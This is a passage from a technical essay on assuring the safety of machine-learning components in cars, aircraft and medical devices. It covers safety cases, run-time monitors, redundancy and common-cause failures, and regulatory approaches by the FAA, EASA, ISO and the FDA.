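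The same difficulty arises with a new kind of road. Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets, and its record there includes few of the situations a car meets at freeway speed. In 2026 the company restricted its freeway driving after problems around construction zones, and in June it decided on another recall. According to the report filed with NHTSA (2026), it began installing the corrected software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The 271 million miles provided very little evidence of how the corrected version would behave in a freeway construction zone, and the nine days between installation and return gave it almost no chance to build up a driverless record there.

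## Safety cases and protective design around a component that cannot be traced

Somebody has to decide whether to allow a car on the road before it has a driving record there. At that point the evidence about its neural network is partial and may include test scores, a few proofs, and notes on how the team chose its data. Engineers use this evidence to support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They can also design the rest of the system so that less depends on the network.

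### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They work at the University of York, like the team behind the lane-keeping example. One of their main examples is a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing. The method has six stages:

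1. Scope. Safety engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and give the component its share of the requirements. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. If a conventional part provides a backup, the component's share may be smaller.
2. Requirements. The team turns this into quantities it can measure. The network must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place them within 5 pixels of their true position, whatever their pose and in all the light expected in use. Experts review the translation, or simulate a car that just meets these numbers and see whether it is safe.
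3. Data. The team sets requirements for the data as well, then looks for gaps. A road-sign classifier with 43 signs, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to check.
4. Learning. The developers train several candidate networks, test them, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification. Other people test the chosen network on data they have hidden from the developers and collected in order to make it fail. A developer who knew which image caused a failure could train the network on that image and leave the general weakness in place.
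6. Deployment. Engineers install the network, list the errors they expect from it, and design the car to tolerate them. They also monitor their assumptions. If the network is meant only for daylight, the car must measure the light and hand over to a driver when it gets too dark.

Each stage ends with a written argument, so a reviewer can follow a requirement from the hazard down to a test result. This forward tracing covers the data more fully than most developers' records do, but the method does not trace the weights back to requirements. It also assumes that the engineers gave the component the right requirements, and others must argue that the test environment resembles the real one.

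A safety case can follow all six stages and still contain a weak step. In one of the York examples, a network that needs 80% accuracy cannot achieve it in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If errors were independent, a network that is right in 80% of frames would produce a correct majority over five frames 94% of the time. But errors usually occur together in neighbouring frames, and then voting improves accuracy very little.

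*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error. The stages overlap for these systems because the reward that developers choose for training also influences which situations the system tries, and so what data it learns from.

### From a gap in the data to a failure

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes the chain of events that a safety case has to interrupt. Suppose the training images include too few people in wheelchairs. This *cause* leaves an *insufficiency* in the network, which has no effect until somebody in a wheelchair crosses the road. The network then makes an *error* by missing them. The error becomes a *failure* only if no other part of the system, such as radar, compensates for it.

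A poor specification can start the same chain. If the requirement is only to detect a pedestrian in the road, nobody has decided how much of the person must be visible or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The developers then have no basis for choosing the data.

Burton sorts the evidence into four categories. Engineers can measure the failure rate directly, test for particular insufficiencies, measure what share of errors the safeguards catch in operation, and improve the design or the data. He expects that one category alone will usually not be enough. Even a good combination supports the conclusion only inductively, and he calls the remaining step a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible.

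### One small claim: pedestrians within 40 metres

Suppose a company has to argue that its driverless taxi misses pedestrians within 40 metres rarely enough. At 50 km/h the taxi needs about 23 metres to stop, 7 during a half-second delay and 16 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 17 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At ten frames a second, a miss therefore means failing to report a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames.

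Suppose also that the hazard analysis allows one such miss in 100,000 encounters. The company plans to meet this limit with a camera network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a radar check that catches nine out of ten of those misses.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi can stop within 40 m | Braking tests and the calculation above | Icy roads; people who step out closer than 40 m |
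| Twelve missed frames is the right definition of a miss | Hazard analysis and simulation | People whom the system reports in the wrong place |
| The test data represent the operating domain | Counts of images by light, weather and how much of the person is hidden | Conditions that nobody thought to list |
| The network misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, on hidden data | Whether the encounters are really independent; any later version of the network |
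| The radar catches 90% of the network's misses | Tests in which engineers make the network fail | Whether misses in service are like these |
| Conditions stay within those tested | Light and weather sensors | Changes that the sensors do not measure |

The radar step is probably the weakest. If the network is good enough to pass the previous step, it produces too few misses to test the radar, so engineers have to provoke some, perhaps by covering part of the lens. If the radar catches 45 of 50 provoked misses, the measured share is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%. At 78%, the system would miss about one pedestrian in 45,000, more than twice as many as the hazard analysis allows. Covering the lens also leaves the radar unaffected, whereas heavy rain may impair both sensors. Burton warns that there may be no effective safeguard in operation for some missed objects,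 in which case the network itself has to be better.

The company can keep checking the safety argument after launch. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends monitoring lesser claims whose violation gives early warning, such as a rule that the car stays a metre away from pedestrians. The taxi could record everyone it first detects at less than 40 metres. An unexpected number of late detections would reveal a problem before anybody was hurt, but the taxi would have no record of a pedestrian it never detected.

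### A verified controller at the boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between making a learned component trustworthy and designing the system so that the component needs little trust. They prefer the second approach for high-risk systems, because they think nobody can currently understand a large network well enough for the first. Collins Aerospace's slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), acknowledge that a learned component "may still contain surprises" and describe a surrounding design intended to keep them from affecting safety. Engineers then do not have to find the component's unintended behaviour in advance, as long as they can limit its consequences.

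The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex* pattern, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace to a 2001 paper by Sha. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the system most of the time. When the system approaches the edge of its safe region, a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified controller.

For example, a neural network might fly a drone that must stay inside a fenced area, with a simple controller that takes over if the drone gets too close to the boundary. If the drone approaches at 20 m/s and the controller can slow it down at 4 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. If checking and switching take half a second, it travels another 10 metres. Whatever made the network fly towards the boundary, checking and switching must therefore begin at least 60 metres from it, plus a margin for wind and errors in the measured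 position.

Engineers can now trace the requirement *the drone shall not leave the area* in both directions, because a few lines of ordinary software and a conventional navigation system fulfil it. The design does nothing to keep the drone from hitting a crane inside the area.

Winther and Fredriksen's *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025) applies the pattern to existing plants. If the old controller also has to keep the plant safe, engineers must support the claims that the monitor switches to it before the plant becomes unsafe, that it can recover the plant from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so. Whether this is possible depends largely on how fast the plant can change.

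If the plant also has an independent shutdown system, mistakes by the AI mainly reduce reliability. The AI could even keep learning in service, since the safety argument does not depend on its behaviour.

### Input filters and output checks

The drone's monitor needs only a position and a speed, but a monitor for a camera network has to determine whether the network can handle the current image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this, using runway detection as an example. One monitor checks that the aircraft is within the operating domain. Another rejects images that differ too much from the training data. A third checks the network's internal activity or output for signs that this particular network is about to fail. The distinction matters because a network may handle an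 unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a person detector on 2,693 everyday photographs of people. The detector found 64.3% of the people when it processed every photograph. Three standard filters for unfamiliar images, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, barely helped, since the detector still found only about 65% of the people in the photographs they let through.

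Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor is another neural network, trained on photographs in which the detector had or had not missed somebody. It compares the detector's internal activity with that of a general-purpose vision model. In the photographs the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one person in six, and a car would need some other way to protect the people in the photographs the monitor rejected.

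The advantage nearly disappeared on unusual images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather. Across six collections of such images, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people when used with the new monitor and 32.8% when used with one of the standard filters. This is a serious limitation, because distribution shift is one of the main reasons to have a monitor.

Monitoring several frames together may help detect failures. *TRIM* (2026) reports that a monitor for laser-based detection recognised failures better from the detector's activity over time than from single frames.

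Output checks are simpler. A pedestrian does not vanish, so the system can keep tracking someone the network loses for a few frames. It can also reject an object that moves impossibly fast. These checks work fairly well on false or interrupted detections, but if the network never detects a person, its output contains nothing to check.

### When two channels fail together

The remaining option is a second channel that looks for pedestrians independently. Suppose two channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects somebody. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, encounters. The team could then test each channel on about 3,000 encounters instead of testing the pair on 3 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses this kind of reduction in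 testing for automated driving and warns that it is invalid if the channels can fail for the same reasons.

Now suppose the developers trained both channels on the same images, and that a share β of each channel's misses comes from gaps in those images. Both channels miss these pedestrians together. If *p* is the miss rate of each channel, the chance that both miss is

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
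|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the pair fails about 100 times as often as the simple multiplication predicts.

Separate training data do not guarantee independence either. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, and each channel misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and 0.05% in clear weather. Each channel then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall, as before. Even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 40,000 encounters, nearly always in fog.

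Conventional software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which different programmers wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake accounted for most of these joint failures. Later work found that using several versions together can still be more reliable than using one.

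*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring what fraction of the expected gain in reliability a group of programs achieves. The measure is useful for comparing designs but could mislead a safety engineer. For the two pedestrian channels with 10% common causes, it is about 90%, because redundancy has removed nine tenths of the misses, yet the safety claim would still be wrong by a factor of 100.

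Using different types of sensor reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and laser sensors may both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty separating it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software and calibration faults can corrupt the combined picture, and that each sensor may still appear healthy when there is a calibration fault.

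Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse channels are generally more reliable than a single one, but see no feasible way to validate that their failures are independent. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million. Confirming that rate directly would take about 300 million cases without a joint failure, and redundancy was supposed to avoid the need for that much testing. Tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal clear signs of dependence.

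### Can a simple checker protect a car?

Independence matters most for perception. If a conventional checker relies on an object list, such as those Zheng and colleagues propose, it cannot protect a pedestrian whom the learned component has left off the list. To catch the omission, the checker must detect objects on the road independently. If that also requires machine learning, engineers face the original problem again in the checker.

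Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that learned perception is not yet an adequate basis for strong assurance. Of the eight designs they compare, only the four with a conventionally engineered backup can support such assurance.

Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic. They think radar or laser sensors with simple rules can handle collision avoidance, which would leave AI to make the ride smoother. They argue that an emergency brake has to detect a solid object ahead but does not have to identify it. Only a few responses are possible at the last second, mainly braking and swerving.

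Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a simple backup, such as automatic emergency braking, is enough to make a self-driving car safe. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at intersections. A crude checker may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system had correctly decided to drive over. Making the checker less sensitive creates another danger, as with the one-second delay that Uber added to avoid braking for false alarms.

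Their compromise comes from nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a separate system shuts it down if both fail. In a car, a second learned system could detect the box as an unidentified obstacle and change lanes early. Its purpose would be to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate, and safety would not depend on it.

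Designers can also make the task easier. A shuttle on its own closed track does not need sophisticated perception. On ordinary roads, a car could switch between several simple backups, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. It would then need a reliable way to recognise which situation it was in.

A simple checker is most convincing when the hazard is a collision with something solid. A collision checker would not have solved Waymo's problem with school buses, because the cars avoided hitting the buses but broke the rule to remain stopped. Radar can detect a large stationary vehicle, but a checker for that rule would have to recognise a school bus and its flashing lights. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection therefore applies fully to requirements like this one.

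### The National Academies' research agenda

The National Academies conclude that safe use of machine learning in physical systems needs a new engineering discipline, and list ten research gaps. Several correspond to doubts in the 40-metre argument. Engineers lack good tools for specifying what the data must contain. They also lack public test collections that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a mistake in each could cause. With such a collection, a team could train a network to keep the risk low even if the mix of scenarios changed.

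Two of the gaps concern uncertainty. Some methods can already give a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%, but comparable methods are missing for complex predictions, such as the future paths of everybody around a car. Developers also have to adjust the stated probabilities to the conditions in which the system is used. This is practical for paths, since the car can see a few seconds later where people went.

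The agenda also calls for practical ways to prevent or detect shortcuts. It describes the goal for safety-critical systems as a guarantee that every learned relationship has a causal basis. This goal may be too strict, since models restricted to causal features did worse in Nastl and Hardt's comparison. A guarantee that the relationships remain stable throughout the operating domain would be closer to what a safety case needs.

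The National Academies judged current verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. They named VGGNet16 as a challenge, and the winner of the 2026 competition has since settled every question posed about it. They also criticized proofs about simple changes to an image because these often do not cover real changes such as the weather, and that criticism still applies.

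The largest gap may be in evaluating whole systems. Researchers mostly evaluate a model by itself, whereas a safety case needs evidence about the model together with its sensors, monitors and backups, in its operating environment and after every update. The National Academies found little on this in research, standards or engineering practice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examined run-time monitoring and plans for handling failures, and concluded that assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances.

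## What regulators accept, and the first attempts at certification

A product can enter service only if a regulator accepts its safety case. Aviation regulators have had to judge learned components without a finished standard, so they have started with functions whose failure would do little harm.

### A neural network that recommends a cruising height

The height at which an airliner burns the least fuel changes during a flight as the aircraft gets lighter. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a height to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate the best height but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the function was a good first trial because little could go wrong. It is level D, and the pilots decide whether to follow its advice.

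The FAA dealt with it through an *issue paper*, a document in which the agency and a company settle how a novel design can satisfy existing regulations. Collins first submitted a white paper that described the network's design and operating domain, explained how engineers had collected the data and trained the network, and gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on a *means of compliance*, the evidence that will count as satisfying the rules. It applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment, but does not itself approve a product. Collins got no concession for the network being only a small part of a larger program.

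Much of this evidence is statistical validation, which can provide most of the assurance this function needs. About 3,000 representative hours without a failure would be enough to support the rate that the FAA tolerates for a minor failure condition. The conventional algorithm also gives testers the right answer for any input they try, a reference that developers of runway and pedestrian detectors lack. If the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as weight and air temperature, engineers might be able to prove limits on the recommendations, as others did for the collision-avoidance networks.

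The pilots are a further safeguard, though perhaps a weaker one than they seem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. This weakness matters less for a system that recommends a cruising height than it would for a landing aid, because a poor recommendation mostly wastes fuel and pilots normally need permission from air traffic control to change height.

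### A hypothetical landing system at level A

The FAA has also sponsored research on the most critical aircraft systems. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety argument for a neural network whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Their hypothetical system keeps the aircraft's nose pointing along the runway after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. The team came mainly from General Electric companies, and its conclusions are not FAA policy.

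The argument uses the three *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. A product needs all three. *Intent* means that the requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the product. *Correctness* means that the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the product beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

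For the train door controller, Intent would cover whether 5 km/h is the right limit, and Correctness would cover whether line 1 enforces it. The depot lines would fail Innocuity because they can open the doors at 200 km/h. Innocuity is a little more lenient than two-way tracing, since surplus code may stay if someone shows it is harmless.

The team chose the runway system by scoring four candidates. They gave the highest weight to several criteria, including how easily the results could be published, and no weight to the maturity of the existing verification evidence. The study is therefore a trial of a form of argument, not the evidence for a real product.

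The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit. There, an input filter blocks images that are too unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic, so the steering function is assigned level A.

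The network and its data already existed. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. A simulated camera on the right wing of a Cessna took one picture a second as the plane moved along a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under an overcast sky. To keep the network simple enough for verification tools, its creators reduced each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 brightness values. Layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons turn these 128 values into the two outputs, so the network has only about 2,300 parameters to train.

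They trained four networks on one kind of light each, and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. The 26,396 test images gave these errors:

| Training images | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast sky | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
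| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network does as well under an overcast sky as on afternoon images, but its error at night is 21 times as large. A held-out test on afternoon images would have given an error of 3.3 without revealing the problem at night. Training on all conditions helps a great deal. The fifth network, trained this way, has a lower error at night than the network trained only on night images, but its night error is still four to six times its daylight error. Its average error over the whole test set is 6.4, which is not close to its error in daylight or at night.

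These errors are hard to interpret for a landing because each figure combines the squared position error, in metres, with the squared angle error, in degrees. If the figure is simply their sum, 15.7 could mean a typical position error of 4 metres with a perfect angle, or a typical angle error of 4° with a perfect position. An aircraft rolling at 30 m/s with its heading 4° off drifts about 2 metres sideways every second. Whether that is acceptable depends on the width of the runway and how soon the next image corrects it, so the two errors need separate limits.

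The data also fit the design poorly because they include no images from two of its three cameras, which point at the runway from the nose and the left wing.

### What the requirements ask of the network

Paul and colleagues give one example of a requirement at each level of the design:

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception unit | It "shall compute the angle between the aircraft centerline and the runway centerline" while the aircraft approaches and lands |
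| Neural network | It must do the same "when the ANN receives a filtered image" (ANN stands for artificial neural network) |
| Training images | They "shall include data augmentation that exercises all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" with a possible effect on the output in foreseeable conditions |
| Flight management system | It "shall announce a lateral position determination failure" if the values from the three units "disagree for 10 consecutive cycles" |

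The first two requirements set no limit on the error in the angle. A network that was always wrong by 20° would still compute an angle, so no test result could show that it had failed. Whatever the faults in their numbers, the York team's lane-keeping requirements at least limited the position error to 0.66 metres.

Developers elsewhere do write such limits. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) states requirements as thresholds on error measures, with confidence intervals. Its method for checking them is *bootstrapping*, in which a computer draws many random samples from the test results, with repetition, and records how much the error measure varies between them. A network could fail a requirement of this kind, which might be that the average error is below 2% with 95% confidence.

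The runway requirements also cover the network's angle output but not its sideways distance output, although the flight management system steers by both. An engineer tracing back from the outputs would find that the distance has no requirement, just as the depot lines had none. The requirements cover both the approach and the landing, but all the training images show an aircraft already on the runway. These requirements are examples from a research study, and a real project would presumably have more, but the gaps are easy to find because the requirements are written down.

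The only low-level requirement is that developers add altered copies of images, such as tilted or noisy ones, to the training data. It does not specify what the network must do. A reviewer can check that the copies were added, but the network may still misjudge a tilted image. The requirement also covers only known variations, so it offers no protection against one that nobody has thought of.

The team calls it a *derived requirement*, which in aviation means one that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. It came from the safety assessment, which had identified wrong answers on slightly distorted images as a possible failure of the network. Forward tracing therefore stops at the statement that the network shall compute the angle. A separate trace connects a hazard to the training data, but neither trace reaches the network's weights.

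### Why Innocuity depended on other parts of the aircraft

To show Innocuity directly, the team would have had to find the parts of the network that no requirement asks for and show that they are harmless. Paul and colleagues accept that this is not always possible for a neural network, so they argue from the opposite direction:

1. A failure condition is any behaviour of the network that could contribute to unacceptable harm in the larger system. This includes occasional wrong answers, even though everybody expects a network to give some.
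2. The safety assessment identifies all of these failure conditions.
3. For each one, a requirement on the perception unit or on a later part of the system reduces the risk to an acceptable level.
4. It follows that no part of the network, whatever it does, can cause unacceptable harm.

The conclusion follows if the second step is complete, which the team concedes in a footnote is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world. The argument avoids an infeasible search through the weights, but it relies instead on a list of failures that nobody can show to be complete.

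The third step required the team to look beyond the network. The aircraft may meet an ordinary view of the runway that is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may get it wrong. The perception unit has no correct answer to check its output against, so no requirement on the unit can ensure that the mistake is caught. The team had done without protection against such mistakes for a level D function. For level A, it added two more cameras and perception units and used the flight management system to compare the results.

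Most of the safety claim now depends on that comparison, which would not work if all three units made the same error. If they all contain the network in the table, they are all much less accurate at night and may well agree on a wrong position. The requirement calls for an announcement only when they disagree. It also doesn't specify how far apart two values must be to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. At one image a second, as in the training data, ten cycles would take ten seconds, during which an aircraft at 30 m/s rolls 300 metres. One version of the system has no human supervisor, so an announcement would have to trigger some automatic response.

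Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple illustration and say there are other ways to do it. They leave open, among other questions, how to quantify a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures at run time. A level A argument would need answers to all three.

### Learning assurance and the W

No developer could currently submit such a system to EASA, the European regulator. EASA has said that it will at first accept only learned components that are trained in advance by supervised learning and contain no level A or B items. It began with general guidance, published in concept papers from 2021 onwards, whereas the FAA began with individual projects.

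The central idea in the European guidance is *learning assurance*. EASA, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, defines this as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope sufficiently well with new and disturbed inputs. The wording closely follows the definition of development assurance for conventional software. The main difference is that developers look for errors in the data and training as well as the design.

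Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of ever larger parts. For a learned component, the joint American and European standards group draws two Vs side by side, which make a W:

1. Going down the first V, engineers write the component's requirements, set requirements for the data, collect and prepare the data, and train the model.
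2. Coming up, they test the trained model against its requirements on data that played no part in training.
3. Going down the second V, they convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
4. Coming up again, they check that the converted model still performs as well as the trained one, and then test it within the whole system.

The second V exists because developers train networks on powerful computers with software that may not be suitable for an aircraft. Converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer can change its results slightly, for example through different rounding. EASA wants developers to document every conversion step and show that it does not make the model worse. If they later change the aircraft's computer, they have to work out which evidence they must produce again.

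The W gives reviewers a record of every step, including which data and training run produced the installed version. But at the bottom of the first V, it has the same gap as every other method. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that the low-level design "is not directly traceable to functional needs". EASA also accepts that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down. It expects additional safety measures where developers cannot get full insight into a model's logic.

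### The European rule proposal and the missing standard

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for binding European rules on AI in aviation. EASA describes the proposal, which is deliberately general, as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training trade press, quotes the agency as saying that the rules classify systems by their authority and then adjust the assurance to the effect on safety. The rules initially limit how critical a learned component may be, and they forbid it to keep learning in service. Developers must define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, and monitor the system after its introduction.

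This is the first of two proposals, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The second will connect the general rules to existing regulations for particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

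In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a new draft of its concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and *advanced automation*, in which the human may be far away or absent. The General Electric system without a supervisor would count as advanced automation. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to wait until 2050 to approve systems that people cannot override.

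The international standard has not been published either. The group behind the Statement of Concerns has been writing it as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from the first American ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

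The draft presented in 2025 covers only models that developers train in advance by supervised learning, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment gives level A or B, because the group, which includes the regulators, had been unable to agree on guidance for those levels. Judging by their titles, none of the companion documents planned up to mid-2027 covers level A or B.

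The limit falls near the point where testing stops being practical. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying non-stop without a failure would need about four months to support the tolerable rate for a major failure condition (level C), and 34 years for a hazardous one (level B). Software levels are not failure rates, and the group may have had other reasons for the limit. Still, a developer who doubts the process evidence has a realistic chance of checking the result by measurement at level C, but not at level B.

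### Judging the model or the way people made it

The FAA helped to write the draft but has reservations about it. It thinks the standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and then supply evidence from the deployed system:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
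- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected error in use
- how much statistical confidence the outputs deserve
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA's objection is strong. Conventional software also depends on a careful process, but that process produces code that a reviewer can read, while training produces weights. Even a careful training process can produce models that behave differently, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did when only the random seed changed. Evidence about the process therefore can't show which of those behaviors the model installed in an aircraft will have.

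Europe has the better case on the data. Most of the six characteristics are measurements on a sample, and nobody can interpret them without knowing how the team chose the sample and whether it was already used during development. The afternoon network's 3.3 is accurate for the finished model, but only the record of the data shows that the figure leaves out the night. In practice the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since EASA also wants performance measured on independent data, and the FAA asked Collins how it had collected its data and trained its model.

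The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean what a model does with inputs from outside its operating domain. A network that brakes for crossings instead of people would go wrong inside its domain, so under the FAA's definition its failures would count only as part of the expected error, where a good average can hide them. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA's 2024 roadmap calls for AI decisions to be traceable to requirements. The six characteristics do not provide this traceability, and the General Electric team, working for the FAA, found that it is not always possible.

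One view from industry takes the FAA's position further, holding that a regulator should judge a function by its behaviour, regardless of whether engineers implemented it with a neural network or ordinary code. The standards group's slides come close to this view. They describe a deployed model as simply software, which is either correct and qualified or neither, and state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

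This is convincing for the cruising height, because the pilots get a number either way and the conventional algorithm defines what it should be. For a pedestrian detector, the behaviour that matters includes its response to a vast number of images that nobody will ever test, so how the detector is implemented affects how much a reviewer can conclude from the tests. Two tests were enough for the 5 km/h limit only because the reviewer could also read the comparison in the code.

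The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, agrees that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, but draws the opposite conclusion. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing and decisions nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly every neural network that works on camera images, including any that might detect a runway better than pilots do.

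### Cars, industrial machinery and medical devices

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard. It calls for developers to derive the AI system's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage data through a separate life cycle, and combine the evidence into an assurance argument. This approach resembles the York method much more than it does the aviation standards. Manufacturers must justify their own limits on errors, but they do not have to link individual weights to requirements.

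ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers safety functions in general, such as a system that stops a machine when somebody comes too close. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, developers can apply existing safety standards in full. In the second, they can't apply those standards in full, but they can identify the properties the system needs and methods that would reduce the risk enough. In the third, nobody yet knows how to identify such properties and methods. As a technical report, the document contains advice but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

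Medical regulators rely on statistical validation far more openly. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and 89.5% of those without it.

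It would be unfair to judge that error rate by the standards of an aviation regulator, who would not accept it in a landing aid. The disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result are supposed to be retested within a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The requirement is a modest percentage, so a trial of ordinary size can show whether the software meets it.

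The FDA can also approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes which parts of the model it intends to modify, how it will test each new version and what results would be good enough. A test result applies only to the version tested, so the plan requires new tests for each version, but this works only if those tests catch whatever the retraining breaks.

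### Utah's first 500 patients

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot scheme that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the terms. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after it is made, and then only a weekly sample.

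The state is approving the system in stages, by observing how it performs on real patients rather than on a test set. The safeguards are strongest at the start, when there is the least evidence. If the doctors find no errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the bound falls to about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. A system that made a mistake with one patient in 500 would still have a 37% chance of making none in those 500 patients.

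If doctors checked 50 prescriptions a week and never found an error, they would need another 50 weeks to bring the bound down to 0.1%. All these figures hold only if the company doesn't change the model in the meantime, later patients resemble the earlier ones, and the doctors recognise every error they review.

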